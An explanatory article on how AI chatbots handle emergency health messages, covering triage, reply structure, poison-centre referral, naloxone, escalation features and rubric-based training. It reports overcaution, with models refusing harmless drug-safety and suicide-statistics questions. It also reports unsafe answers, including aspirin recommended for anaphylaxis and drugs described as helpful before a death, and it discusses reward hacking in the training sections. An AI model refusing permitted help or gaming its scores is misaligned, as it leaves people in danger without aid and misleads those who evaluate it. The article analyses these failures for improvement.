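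The formula doesn't measure whether the advice is correct or in the right order, and some short instructions are still hard to follow. Dispatch protocols often ask for compressions 50 to 60 millimetres deep. Kim, Lee and colleagues questioned whether people without recent training can judge that depth, so they asked them to draw a 50-millimetre line, press a plate to that depth and do compressions. "Push hard" is less exact, but it doesn't require anyone to estimate millimetres. For hand position, dispatchers in the manikin trial *Are two or four hands needed for elderly female bystanders* read aloud "Place the heel of your hand on the breastbone", which a person can do while hearing it.

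### Reading a phone while using it to call

The child who typed the message probably has one phone, which is needed for the call. The call screen then covers the chat. Getting back to it takes a swipe or two, and then someone has to hold the phone or lean over it while pushing on a chest.

So the written reply only has to get the child to dial and guide them through the seconds before a dispatcher starts giving instructions. In the trial with the dispatchers' script, the researchers put the phone on loudspeaker next to the manikin's head, which is a sensible place for it in a real emergency too.

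People using a voice assistant don't have to read, but they can't skip ahead either, so a two-minute spoken answer is worse than text that takes two minutes to read. *Empowering Educators to Build AI Chatbots in Health Professions Education*, a guide for teachers who build practice chatbots, advises keeping spoken replies short and avoiding lists, which are disorienting when read aloud. This is design advice rather than an experimental result. A spoken reply should give one instruction, pause, and then give the next. It should also stop when the emergency call connects, so that the caller doesn't have to follow two voices.

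### People who are alone, offline or afraid to call

Telling people to call 911 doesn't address the reasons some of them won't reach a dispatcher or won't try. Murk and colleagues list these reasons: the service may not exist where they live, they may not share a language with the dispatcher, the audio may be bad, the call may drop, or they may fear the police or the cost.

A patient who is alone should unlock the front door after the call, then sit or lie down near it. Advice meant for a bystander, such as watching for changes in speech, is useless to them.

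Someone who can reach an online chatbot but has no phone signal is probably on Wi-Fi. Many phones can call over Wi-Fi, and in many countries a phone can use any available network for an emergency call, so the reply should tell the person to try calling emergency services anyway. If that fails, the next step is to send someone to a neighbour or the road for help. This is the one situation in which the chatbot's first-aid instructions may be the only help available, so they should be longer.

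The system should be truthful about cost. In the United States, the call and the dispatcher's coaching are free, but an ambulance may lead to a large bill. A reply shouldn't raise this unprompted, because it would give people who hadn't thought about money a reason to hesitate. If the person says they can't afford an ambulance, repeating "call 911" is likely to end the conversation. For a suspected stroke, a reply could say that an ambulance is safest, but that if they still won't call, someone else should drive them to an emergency department now. Being driven there is much better than staying in bed. For a cardiac arrest, the reply should say that driving to the hospital is not an alternative to calling an ambulance.

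Fear of police matters most in overdoses. Many American states protect callers from some drug charges, but the laws vary, so a system should not promise immunity. It can say that the person may die without help, and explain how to give naloxone while the ambulance is on its way.

An answer system is better placed than most bystanders to help a caller who struggles with the dispatcher's language. It can write a sentence in that language for the caller to read out, such as "My father is not breathing normally", with a translation in the caller's language underneath.

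### Three replies to the father's child

Suppose one system replies to the message about the collapsed, snoring father with a 350-word essay. It opens with sympathy, describes fainting, seizures, stroke and cardiac arrest as possible causes, and doesn't say to call 999 until about the 200th word. Every statement is correct, and the essay covers more guideline steps than the other replies, so a checklist would give it the highest score.

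At 240 words a minute, a normal pace for silent reading, the child reaches "999" after 50 seconds. Dispatchers in Copenhagen took about two and a half minutes to begin CPR instructions. With a dispatcher that fast, compressions would start well over three minutes after the child began reading. The child would also have to choose between the listed causes, and the trial by Bean and colleagues suggests they would be unlikely to choose well.

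A second system replies only "Call emergency services immediately." That takes a second to read and is much better than the essay. But it leaves the child to remember the number, gives them nothing to do while the phone rings, and doesn't correct the most dangerous misunderstanding, which is that snoring means breathing. The child may then tell the dispatcher that the person is breathing.

A third reply could run:

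- Call 999 now, on speaker.
- Tell them he collapsed and is making snoring noises.
- If he won't wake up, treat the snoring as not breathing.
- Lay him flat on his back.
- Push hard and fast on the middle of his chest.
- Keep going until the call handler says stop.

This is 49 words, takes about 12 seconds to read and scores between second and third grade on the formula. The call comes first, so a child who reads only that line has still done the most important thing. By following the second line, the child gives the crucial clue to someone trained to recognise it, even if they never read the third.

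One weakness of this reply is that a man who is unconscious after a seizure may also snore, and he could get compressions he doesn't need. Resuscitation councils accept that risk, and the dispatcher can stop the compressions within a minute or so. The reply also somewhat resembles the checklists that the American Heart Association advises against for lay rescuers. The best argument for it is that it is short enough to read before starting, and the dispatcher takes over by voice soon afterwards. A manikin trial could test in a few weeks whether people follow it faster than the other two replies.

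### When conditional advice lets people wait

The third line of that reply is conditional, and it works because the child can check the condition immediately by shouting. The advice in the Winters complaint was also conditional. If the complaint is accurate, the condition was eight to ten more episodes of something already dangerous, so following the advice meant staying at home while he got worse.

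However evaluators score such advice, the patient needs to be able to check the condition now. People in the trial already leaned towards less urgent care, so the default should be to get help when the patient can't check or the result is unclear.

Advice for later, such as "see a doctor if it gets worse", belongs only in replies to people who can safely wait, and it needs to include specific signs and a time limit. Someone whose breathing gets slightly worse each hour may never notice when it has "got worse", but they can test whether they meet a condition such as "if you can't finish a sentence without stopping for breath, call 999".

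For the person who has been taking extra paracetamol for toothache, a reply might be: "Don't take any more tonight. Count what you've had since yesterday. If it's more than the packet allows, or you aren't sure, get urgent medical advice now, even if you feel fine." The packet is probably within reach, so the count takes a minute, and someone who is unsure is told to get help instead of going to bed. "Even if you feel fine" addresses the reason for waiting that this person gave in their first message.

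## When should the system refuse, hand over to a person or call for help itself?

That reply about the paracetamol declines to say whether another dose is safe, which is what the writer wanted to know, but it still tells them what to do. Some people think a chatbot should decline far more and, in any emergency, only tell the person to call for help.

### The case for saying only "call"

The argument for this kind of abstention has three premises and a conclusion:

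1. First-aid instructions from an answer system may be wrong, and wrong instructions can hurt someone.
2. A dispatcher helps more than an answer system can.
3. The person can reach a dispatcher immediately.
4. Therefore the system should tell the person to call and add nothing.

AI systems make mistakes. In 2024, researchers instructed two models not to give specific treatment advice, but both still gave it in time-critical emergencies, according to *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*. For anaphylaxis, GPT-4 recommended adrenaline, the correct drug, but Llama-3 recommended aspirin. Dispatchers are also more useful overall, even if ChatCPR gave more of the steps, because they can send an ambulance and hear how the caller is coping.

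But the possibility of error isn't enough to justify silence. Let e be the chance that the instructions are harmful, B the benefit of good instructions before better help arrives, and H the harm done by bad ones. Giving instructions is better than staying silent when (1 − e) × B > e × H, which rearranges to

e < B / (B + H)

For the collapsed father, B is large, because compressions keep some blood flowing to his brain, and H is small, because he will die if his heart has stopped and nobody acts. If B is ten times H, the instructions are worth giving unless more than nine in ten are harmful. For the person with toothache, approving another dose brings a night's pain relief at best and liver failure at worst. If H is a thousand times B, the system should approve the dose only if its chance of being wrong is below 0.1%, which it can't know without the number of tablets. (The ratios are invented,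 but the order of the two cases is hardly in doubt.)

The assumption that the user can reach a dispatcher fails more often. A hiker with a downloaded model and no signal can't follow the advice to call 911. HandsOnAid, the offline assistant, was built for such situations, and its design shows why it is difficult to abstain in them. Salvi and colleagues had the software skip its reference collection on seven topics that the collection covered poorly, including opioid overdose, burn cooling and when to use a tourniquet. This keeps misleading passages out of the model's input, but the model then answers from its training alone on the topics where good reference material would help most.

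If the call is already under way, telling the user to call 999 is useless too. While the dispatcher is on the line, the system should stay silent unless the caller needs something specific, such as a translation. In less urgent cases, the dispatcher may have hung up. Someone waiting forty minutes for an ambulance with a grandmother who has broken her hip could use advice on how to keep her warm and still, and on which changes mean they should ring again.

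Finally, a choking toddler needs back blows before a dispatcher answers the call, so a reply that leaves out the instructions causes a delay that the dispatcher can't make up.

### The case for always giving instructions

The opposing argument is that the system should always answer in full. Someone who types an emergency into a chatbot may be unable or unwilling to phone for help, and a refusal may send them to a worse source. Imperfect instructions are usually better than none.

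Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans* recounts that in November 2023, Sam Nelson, an 18-year-old Californian, asked ChatGPT how much of a drug he could take without overdosing. ChatGPT refused and told him to speak to a health professional, but he kept returning with drug questions over the next 18 months. UVA Health's *Instead of AI, Try Poison Control* describes a 19-year-old Californian, apparently the same person, who died after taking a combination of drugs that ChatGPT had said would help with his nausea. The refusal didn't stop him from using drugs, but the later answers seem to have done more harm than the refusal. Neither the refusal nor the reassurance gave him information that would have been safe to tell anyone, such as the signs of an overdose and how a friend should respond to them.

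Imperfect instructions are better than none only for some actions, such as chest compressions. Wrongly telling someone "you can stay at home" is worse than giving no advice, because the person loses the treatment they would otherwise have sought.

A system can refuse one part of a reply, such as a dose, a reassurance or a dangerous detail, and still give the first aid. Both arguments leave out this option. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its model to behave, sets a minimum for such partial replies. When life is at risk, Claude should always refer users to emergency services or provide basic safety information, even if it can't go into more detail. This applies even when a business has limited Claude to another subject, so a shop's customer-service bot should still respond to a collapse. The "or" weakens the rule, because a bot that replied only "call 911" about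 the choking toddler would satisfy it.

### When to call a poison centre

A poison centre is a telephone service staffed by specialists in poisoning, often pharmacists, nurses and doctors. They ask what the person took, how much and when, then decide whether the person can stay at home or needs a hospital. They may ring back later to check on them.

In the Oakdale Leader's *Risk Concerns When Asking AI Health Questions*, Craig Smollin, a medical director at California's poison service, says AI assistants can explain what a substance is but "can't safely evaluate an exposure", because the risk depends on age, weight, dose, timing and the exact product. A chatbot could ask about all five, and poison services already offer online tools that do something similar, but models rarely ask for missing facts when they should, and they can't ring back in two hours. Smollin also warns that a chatbot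 may give good advice at first, then unsafe answers when someone rephrases the question.

Poison centres have an interest in recommending themselves, but at least one AI platform has recommended them too. Rutgers Health's *When a pregnant woman accidentally took the wrong medicine* reports that the platform told the woman to contact Poison Control, and that Diane Calello, who directs New Jersey's centre, thought this referral was the most interesting part of the case.

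Poison Help's *AI Medical Diagnosis*, from the American national helpline, tells people in an urgent situation to call 911, go to an emergency room or call Poison Help. A frightened parent needs to know which. The usual division is simple enough to fit in two lines:

- Call an ambulance if the person has collapsed, is having a seizure, is struggling to breathe or won't wake up.
- Call the poison centre if they are awake and breathing normally, even if they feel fine.

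People who overdose on purpose are an exception. They need to go to an emergency department even without symptoms, because they may not report the dose accurately and may still be at risk of self-harm.

The right number also depends on the country. In Britain, the specialist poisons service advises health professionals and the public calls NHS 111, so the writer with the toothache should call 111 if they aren't sure what they have taken. Until somebody answers, the system should tell them to take nothing more, not to try to vomit, and to keep the packet.

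### What the guidelines say about naloxone

Opioids, such as heroin and fentanyl, kill mainly by stopping a person's breathing. Naloxone blocks their effect and can restart breathing. The American Heart Association's October 2025 guidelines were its first to include instructions for the public on when to use naloxone. They list very small pupils, blue or grey lips and slow or shallow breathing among the signs of an overdose.

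*Part 10* (2025), the American Heart Association's guideline for unusual causes of cardiac arrest, advises untrained rescuers to start CPR with breaths if someone may have overdosed, doesn't respond and isn't breathing normally. They can also give naloxone, but must not delay CPR or the emergency call to do so, or stop to see whether it works. Naloxone can take several minutes and more than one dose to work, and it is very unlikely to help someone whose heart has stopped if nobody is doing CPR.

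An answer system could easily get this wrong, even with good sources. The association acknowledges that putting CPR first differs from the prescribing information for naloxone, so a system that retrieves the manufacturer's leaflet may put the spray first. A system could also get rescue breaths wrong. American dispatchers normally coach compressions alone for an adult, but an overdose depletes the blood of oxygen before the heart stops. The caller should tell the dispatcher that drugs may be involved, so that the dispatcher can adjust the instructions.

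A person who wakes up after naloxone can stop breathing again, because the opioid can outlast the naloxone. The association therefore says anyone who responds should be observed in a health care setting. A reply that ends with "give naloxone" omits this advice.

Most of this advice rests on weak evidence. The rule against delaying CPR is expert opinion, and no trial has tested naloxone in cardiac arrest. But *Learning in a crisis moment* notes that naloxone given by mistake won't harm someone who has no opioids in their body.

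People who witness overdoses may well have naloxone with them. In a British study, *Overdose reversal through peer intervention*, 90% of the 160 participants who had seen an overdose said naloxone was available at the scene. These participants used opioids and many had their own kits, so the figure for parents or passers-by is probably much lower. Nearly all reported doing something appropriate, but nine said that someone had walked the person around, which wastes time, so the system could add a short warning such as "Don't walk him around."

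Legal caution is a poor reason to leave naloxone out. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, notes that US federal agencies endorse it and that harm reduction, which means helping people who use drugs to avoid the worst consequences, has its strongest legal support in opioid overdose. It also suggests that courts may ask whether a chatbot gave unsafe guidance that people would foreseeably rely on. By that test, a company faces more legal risk if its chatbot invents a safe dose than if it repeats official advice on naloxone.

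### When drug or suicide words trigger a refusal

Developers train models to refuse requests that could help someone cause harm, and many add separate filters for dangerous topics. A message like "My friend took too many pills and his lips are blue" uses many of the same words as the requests these safeguards are meant to stop.

*HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,160 questions about drug safety. Most models answered nearly everything, but Gemma-3-27B gave valid answers to only a third of the questions about quantities and times. The researchers then supplied passages from harm-reduction sources, which should have made answering easier. Gemma's rate on those questions fell to 6%, and its rate across all questions fell from 89% to 72%. Qwen-3-32B's rate fell from 96% to 59%. The extra drug words in the passages may have triggered refusals. But an answer counted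 as valid only if it followed the instructions, so some of the failures may be answers in the wrong format.

A model can also refuse harmless questions about suicide because of their subject. In a 2025 study described in PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rightly refused every question that clinicians had rated very high risk. On very-low-risk questions, such as requests for statistics, ChatGPT and Claude always answered directly, but Gemini did so only 25% of the time.

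Refusing a person in distress is worse than refusing a student. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models more than 3,000 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, refused or deflected 21% to 28% of them and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 10% to 19%, depending on the set of posts. Most of the others hardly ever refused. However, a model that engages can still reply badly. Depending on the model, 18% to 64% of replies to posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts had at least one problem, such as ignoring the distress or giving inaccurate information.

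The researchers then tried two changes. Labelling posts as expressing suicidal thoughts made the models refuse less, but on the Reddit posts four of the eight models gave more problematic replies and none improved significantly. Giving the models a protocol written with clinicians, which covered how to acknowledge the person, check their immediate safety and direct them to support, reduced problems in 22 of 24 comparisons. With both the label and the protocol, at most 7% of replies had a problem. Another AI model scored the replies, and it may have favoured those that followed the protocol because the protocol resembles its own checklist. The difference is still large, and it suggests that a filter that flags the subject does little good unless the model also has instructions for how to respond.

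None of these tests included requests for first aid, so they show how the failure could happen but not how often it does. Neither model refused in the overdose test by West and colleagues.

A system can also refuse without saying "I can't help with that". *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who seek mental health support from chatbots, counts steering the conversation elsewhere as a refusal. Giving a hotline number can be a refusal in this sense. Someone bleeding heavily from a self-inflicted wound needs to press on it and call an ambulance, and a reply that offers only a crisis line and kind words steers them away from both.

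*PsychoSafe* (2026) proposes a more helpful way to refuse, in four parts: a clear but supportive refusal, a brief calming or self-help step, a referral and a short supportive closing. This is sensible when someone asks for harmful instructions but isn't hurt. If they are already injured or have taken something, the first line should address the physical emergency, and the refusal can come later.

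First-aid advice and dangerous information overlap very little. Instructions for pressing on a wound, rolling a breathing person onto their side or giving naloxone are of no use to anyone planning harm. The system can tell someone with toothache to get help now if they've taken more than the packet allows, which protects them without revealing how much would kill. If a parent asks how many of their own tablets would be dangerous for a toddler, the system can give the poison centre's number and ask whether the child has swallowed any, without stating a dose.

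### How well systems recognise a suicidal crisis

The Mount Sinai team found that ChatGPT Health's crisis alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than in those where the user described how they intended to hurt themselves. "The system's alerts were inverted relative to clinical risk," senior author Girish Nadkarni said in Mount Sinai's press release. This is more troubling than inconsistency alone, because a specific plan usually signals more immediate danger.

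The language models themselves seem to judge such cases better than that. In March and April 2026, Weilnhammer and colleagues tested 15 chatbots on 112 psychiatric cases. They took 28 combinations of a condition and a risk, such as depression with a risk to dependants, and had GPT-5.4 write a case for each at four levels of urgency: routine, within a week, within 24 to 48 hours, and immediately. A psychiatrist checked all the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned each case into a message from the patient or someone close to them, and each chatbot had to pick the level of urgency.

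The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) as less urgent than they were, each time advising that the person be seen within 24 to 48 hours. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the test repeatedly used the same few chatbots and kinds of case. The explanations often described the person as deteriorating badly, but gave the absence of active suicidal intent or violence as the reason for waiting. The chatbots' stated confidence was high in all 23 cases.

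The other 763 of the 786 wrong answers were too urgent. The chatbots did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, getting only 20% right and usually recommending something faster. Clinicians also found the middle levels harder, and two clinicians agreed on the level for a case only 63% of the time. When the researchers dropped the four levels and asked for one sentence of advice, the chatbots recognised 96% of emergencies, so the result doesn't depend on making them choose from a fixed set of levels.

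If models usually rate the urgency of a crisis correctly, the fault behind ChatGPT Health's inverted alerts may lie in whatever triggers them rather than in the model's assessment. This is a guess, since ChatGPT Health wasn't among the 15 models tested. The psychiatric test was also easier than real life in that its messages had a median length of 564 words and contained every relevant fact. Someone in crisis may type only "i cant do this anymore".

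Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that safeguards in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI weakened over long conversations, and that the chatbots tended to end replies with another question instead of referring a teenager to a person. A follow-up question is useful when the answer could change the advice, but when someone already needs a human, it gives them a reason to stay in the chat.

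The hotline also has to be one that serves the user's location. In December 2025, a reporter in London told several chatbots about thoughts of self-harm, as The Verge's *AI chatbot suicide safety failure* describes. ChatGPT and Gemini promptly gave accurate British resources, and suitable ones for other countries when the reporter changed the apparent location. Replika, a companion app, ignored the disclosure, chatted about its name, and gave British numbers only after the reporter asked again.

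### Should the system place the call?

The simplest escalation beyond advice is a "Call 999" button that opens the phone's dialler with the number filled in. The user doesn't have to leave the chat to find the keypad, and there are few false calls because the user still decides whether to call. A button can't help on a laptop, or when the only person present is unconscious.

Some devices already call emergency services automatically. Apple's watches have been able to do so after a hard fall since 2018, and its phones and watches after a severe car crash since 2022. Google's Pixel phones have a similar crash feature. The device first sounds an alarm and counts down so that someone who is unhurt can cancel. Even so, dispatch centres near American ski resorts received many false calls in the winter of 2022–23 from the phones of skiers who had only had minor falls. Roller coasters also set off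 crash detection. Apple later adjusted the software.

A chatbot would have much weaker evidence than a motion sensor. ChatGPT gets health questions from 300 million people a week. If one in ten thousand of them had an emergency, a system that detected 95% of those emergencies and wrongly called emergency services for 1% of everyone else would place 28,500 justified calls a week and about 3 million false ones, or roughly 105 false calls for each justified one. A dispatcher who answered an automated call might also find nobody on the line to question.

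Voice assistants have been less able to call for help than people may expect. An assistant on a phone can use the phone to dial, but a smart speaker may have no phone line, and dispatchers need a location and a callback number. As of 2023, Amazon's speakers couldn't dial 911 directly, and the company sold American customers a subscription that connected them to an agent who could request help. Anyone relying on a speaker for emergencies should find out beforehand what it can do.

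Consent is as hard a problem as false alarms. If the system calls for help without asking, it may bring police to someone who has just described a friend's drug use, or who mentioned suicidal thoughts because a chatbot seemed private. If users learn that this can happen, some will stop mentioning such things, and the system will lose the chance to persuade them to get help. Calling without consent is easier to justify when the patient is unconscious, because almost anyone in that position would want an ambulance. But if somebody else is typing, the system can tell that person to call.

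### Alerting someone the user trusts

OpenAI has chosen a middle course for suicidal crises. Its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, launched in May, that lets an adult nominate one other adult, who has to accept within a week. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests how to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case. If they agree that the danger looks serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way, with a link to advice but none of the chat. Parents can receive similar alerts about a teenager's linked account.

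This design deals with most of the objections to automatic calls. The user has agreed in advance, a person checks each alert before it goes out, and a mistaken alert leads to an awkward phone call from the contact rather than a visit from the police. But OpenAI aims to review cases in under an hour, which is far too slow for someone who has already taken an overdose. The people most at risk may also have nobody to nominate, and a contact may be asleep when the alert arrives. ChatGPT still encourages users to contact a hotline or emergency services when appropriate, and it needs to do so before the review begins.

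Anthropic relies on a banner that appears when a small model detects signs of suicidal thoughts in a Claude.ai conversation, including in fiction. The banner offers a helpline or a chat with a trained professional. The contacts come from a network covering more than 170 countries, according to Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users*. Google's Gemini gave local crisis lines in The Verge's test.

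These features are all for suicide and self-harm. Neither the trusted contact nor the banner would help the man on the floor making snoring noises, and his child would still have to make the emergency call.

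## How can a model be trained and built to handle these queries?

Whether a reply gets the child to make that call depends on how developers trained the model and what they built around it. Developers can most easily change the prompt, for example by stating how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless referral. With more work, they can retrain the model, make it follow a nurse's guideline, put a detector in front of it, build a separate agent for one emergency, or alter its internal activity.

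### How HealthBench scores a reply

To train a model on emergencies, developers need a way to score its replies. A good reply about the collapsed father could take many forms, so they can't score it against a single right answer as they would an exam question. Instead, they often use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria that experts write for a particular conversation.

The best-known collection is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide for people who want to run the test themselves, describes 5,000 conversations with more than 48,000 criteria, developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. A criterion has positive points if it describes something a reply should do, and negative points if it describes something a reply should avoid. A second language model, known as the judge, decides separately for each criterion whether the reply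 meets it. The score is then

score = (sum of points for all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

A reply that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1. A reply with enough faults can score below 0.

Emergency referral is the theme of 482 HealthBench conversations, or 9.6% of the total. In 453 of them, a majority of physicians chose exactly one of three categories, according to *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026). They judged 139 to be emergencies and 134 not to be, while in the other 180 the urgency depended on a missing fact. A good reply in those 180 can either ask for the fact or explain what to do for each possible answer. HealthBench can therefore give credit for conditional advice, which the four-letter scale in the ChatGPT Health study could not.

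### A rubric for the collapsed father

An invented rubric for the message about the father might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the child to call emergency services in the first sentence | +10 |
| Says that snoring or gasping is not normal breathing | +8 |
| Explains how to do chest compressions | +8 |
| Tells the child to put the phone on speaker | +4 |
| Suggests giving the father something to drink | −9 |

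The positive criteria are worth 30 points in total. Suppose one reply is "Call 999 now. If he won't wake up, push hard and fast on the middle of his chest." It earns 18 points and scores 0.60. A longer reply meets all four positive criteria but also suggests giving him a few sips of water to revive him. It earns 30 − 9 = 21 points and scores 0.70. The second reply scores higher, even though water could choke an unconscious man, because the points for its good advice outweigh the penalty.

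*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) includes a separate flag for safety-critical errors that good marks elsewhere cannot cancel. In training, a developer could give every flagged reply the lowest possible reward.

The judge can also make mistakes. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives a high score for a criterion even though the reply lacks the required information or action. A lenient judge might accept "get help as soon as you can" as an instruction to call an ambulance. The proposed remedy includes explicit checks for the required content.

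### How a rubric can teach over-triage

Developers use reinforcement learning to train a model on these scores. The model writes several replies to the same message, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) applied this to HealthBench, using the model being trained as the judge. It used the formula above but raised any negative score to 0, so two replies that both score below zero get the same reward, even if one is much more dangerous.

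A rubric can also teach a model to refer too many people. Suppose the rubrics for emergencies reward referral, and the rubrics for everything else don't penalize needless referrals. When the model can't tell whether a message describes an emergency, referring the person can only raise its reward, so the best strategy is to send everyone to hospital.

Adding a penalty creates a threshold. Let g be the reward gained by referring a real emergency, and l the reward lost by referring someone who doesn't need it. If the probability of an emergency is p, referring raises the expected reward when p × g > (1 − p) × l, or

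p > l / (g + l)

This is the referral threshold again, with rewards in place of harms. With no penalty, l is 0 and so is the threshold.

The formula divides points by each rubric's own positive total, so the points alone don't determine g and l. In the father's rubric, the instruction to call is worth 10 of 30 points, so g is 0.33. Suppose a rubric for a runny nose has only 10 positive points and deducts 5 for sending the person to an emergency department, so l is 0.5. The threshold is then 0.5 / (0.33 + 0.5), or 60%, and the model would learn to refer only when the probability of an emergency was higher than that. A developer who compared the original 10 and 5 points would wrongly calculate a threshold of 33%. Developers should check the rewards after the division, not just the points that physicians assigned.

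The mix of training cases also matters. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorted HealthBench's emergency conversations into the four levels of care from the ChatGPT Health study, partly with new ratings from emergency physicians. Of the 250 conversations with one clear level, 188 (75%) belonged in an emergency department, so a model trained on those 250 alone could do quite well by sending everyone there.

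Current chatbots seem to have the opposite problem when they write freely. Linzmayer and colleagues tested 12 models on 527 clear cases from five sources, and in prose every model under-triaged more often than it over-triaged. GPT-5.4 under-triaged 17.8% of cases and over-triaged 4.9% in prose, compared with 8.5% and 14.2% when it had to pick a letter. Half of the cases were emergencies, which a model can only under-triage, so the case mix explains some of the imbalance in prose, but not the difference between formats, since the cases were the same. Training a model to pick the right letter may therefore do little to improve the replies that people read.

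### What rubric training has achieved

Rubric training raises scores on conversations the model hasn't seen. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), models trained with a reusable set of criteria improved on HealthBench's hardest conversations and on a separate medical test, although that test also uses rubrics. *RubricsTree* (2026) trained on the part of HealthBench whose criteria physicians strongly agreed on, such as emergency referral. This gives the model a more consistent signal, but the choice of threshold matters most in borderline cases, where physicians disagree.

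A model may learn to raise its score by satisfying the judge without becoming more useful, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied this in a small model and found the same patterns, though weaker, on HealthBench. By its count, 76.1% of HealthBench's criteria are about what a reply should contain and 22.5% are about what it should leave out, so a longer reply has more chances to collect points.

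OpenAI now adjusts its HealthBench scores for reply length. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a reply loses 2.99 points out of 100 for each 500 characters beyond 2,000, and shorter replies gain points. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 after this adjustment, compared with 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its replies averaged 1,760 characters, or roughly 300 words, which take more than a minute to read. That average covers every kind of health conversation, and many of them justify a reply that long. For emergencies, though, a rubric has to reward putting the steps in the right order as well as including them.

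OpenAI considers HealthBench close to a "noise ceiling" for the best models, so further differences in score may reflect little difference in quality. It recommends a successor, HealthBench Professional, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5. But the successor tests tasks for clinicians, so progress on it is weak evidence that a model handles messages from frightened relatives better. Both models scored 95.5 on the original HealthBench's agreed criteria. OpenAI gives no separate score for emergency referrals in the system card, and a high average could hide failures on them.

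Scores from different testers may not be comparable either. Inspect Evals reran the agreed criteria on three older models with GPT-4o-mini as judge and got error rates of 19% to 22%. The original paper reported 8% to 12%. The judge may not fully explain the difference, because the rerun also used only 250 conversations and a newer version of one model.

OpenAI's physicians have also reviewed more than 700,000 example replies, and their comments become rubrics. OpenAI reports in a June blog post that physicians found fewer missed warning signs or missed referrals in replies from GPT-5.5 Instant than in replies from older models or replies that other physicians wrote without AI. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rubrics from the effects of other changes between models.

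### Following a nurse's guideline

A rubric judges a reply after the model has written it. ALLMTS, the system that Janiszewski and colleagues described in October 2026, instead controls how the software reaches a disposition. It uses 314 guidelines that American telephone nurses follow for adult callers, and works in four steps:

1. The model reads an intake note and picks out the patient's age, sex and main reason for calling.
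2. A search reduces the 314 guidelines to 50 candidates, and the model chooses one.
3. The model answers every question in that guideline with yes or no. Anything the note doesn't mention counts as no.
4. Ordinary software finds the most urgent question with a yes and returns its disposition. If that question links to a more suitable guideline, the system switches to it and repeats the third step.

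The model reads and answers questions but never chooses the level of care, so it can't send someone to hospital just to be cautious. One test note describes a 59-year-old woman whose left arm went weak for five minutes and then recovered. The correct decision is to send her to the emergency department immediately, even if she feels well.

The test set has 566 invented notes, which a language model drafted, nurse editors corrected, and five experienced telephone nurses checked. GPT-5.2 chose the right disposition for 47% of the notes on its own and 95% when it worked through the guidelines. With the guidelines, over-triage fell from 44% to 2%, and under-triage from 10% to 4%. On a subset of 50 notes, over-triage without the guidelines was 50% under one way of grouping the levels, while ALLMTS over-triaged nobody. ALLMTS got 49 of those 50 notes (98%) right, compared with 94.4% for the nurses.

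Most of the improvement came from giving the model the right text. When Janiszewski and colleagues pasted the chosen guideline into the prompt and let the model pick the disposition itself, accuracy was 90%. Having the model answer the questions one by one added another five percentage points. With an open web search, accuracy was only 50%, which supports restricting a system to approved sources.

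These results overstate how well the method works, as the researchers acknowledge, because each note was meant to test one question from the same guidelines. On two sets of vignettes from other studies, accuracy was only 41% and 58%. Clinical experts thought those vignettes contained too little information to triage without asking the patient a question. Messages from the public usually contain even less information.

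### When the system picks the wrong guideline

Janiszewski and colleagues give no figure for how often ALLMTS chose the wrong guideline, but its design allows three outcomes when it does. In the best case, one of the questions links to the right guideline and the system switches to it. If no question gets a yes, the system returns no disposition, which happened with 9 of the 566 notes. A service could detect that failure and pass the case to a nurse. The dangerous outcome is a yes to a minor question, because the system then returns a precise, well-documented answer to the wrong problem.

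Someone who has been taking extra paracetamol for toothache could get such an answer, just as they could from a nurse who chose the toothache protocol. ALLMTS has some protection against this because its instructions prioritize the most urgent complaint and life-threatening conditions, but the model still has to recognize that the possible overdose is more urgent than the toothache.

Even the overdose guideline could fail, because the number of tablets is missing from the message and the rule is to treat missing information as a no. The same rule is risky for the collapsed father. His child never says he is unresponsive, so on a strict reading the answer to "Is he unconscious?" would be no. The rule suits a nurse's complete notes but not a message typed in panic. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version with a third answer, "unknown", which would lead the system to ask the caller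 a question or hand over to a nurse.

### A separate detector for urgent messages

A developer can also leave the main model unchanged and put a detector in front of it. A small, fast model reads each message and estimates the chance of an emergency. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system immediately shows a fixed reply that experts have checked, and the main model's answer can follow underneath. The threshold can be low because the fixed reply doesn't replace that answer.

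The detector still has to recognise emergencies in ordinary people's messages, and the evidence on that is discouraging. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested how well models sort real questions from a medical website into four categories: self-care, routine appointment, review within 24 to 48 hours, or emergency. The study used macro-F1, which scores each category on how many true cases the model finds and how many of its choices are right, then averages the four scores. A perfect score is 1. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5 with 12 worked examples in its prompt, scored 0.475. BioBERT, an older model trained on medical text, scored 0.378, and chance could explain the difference.

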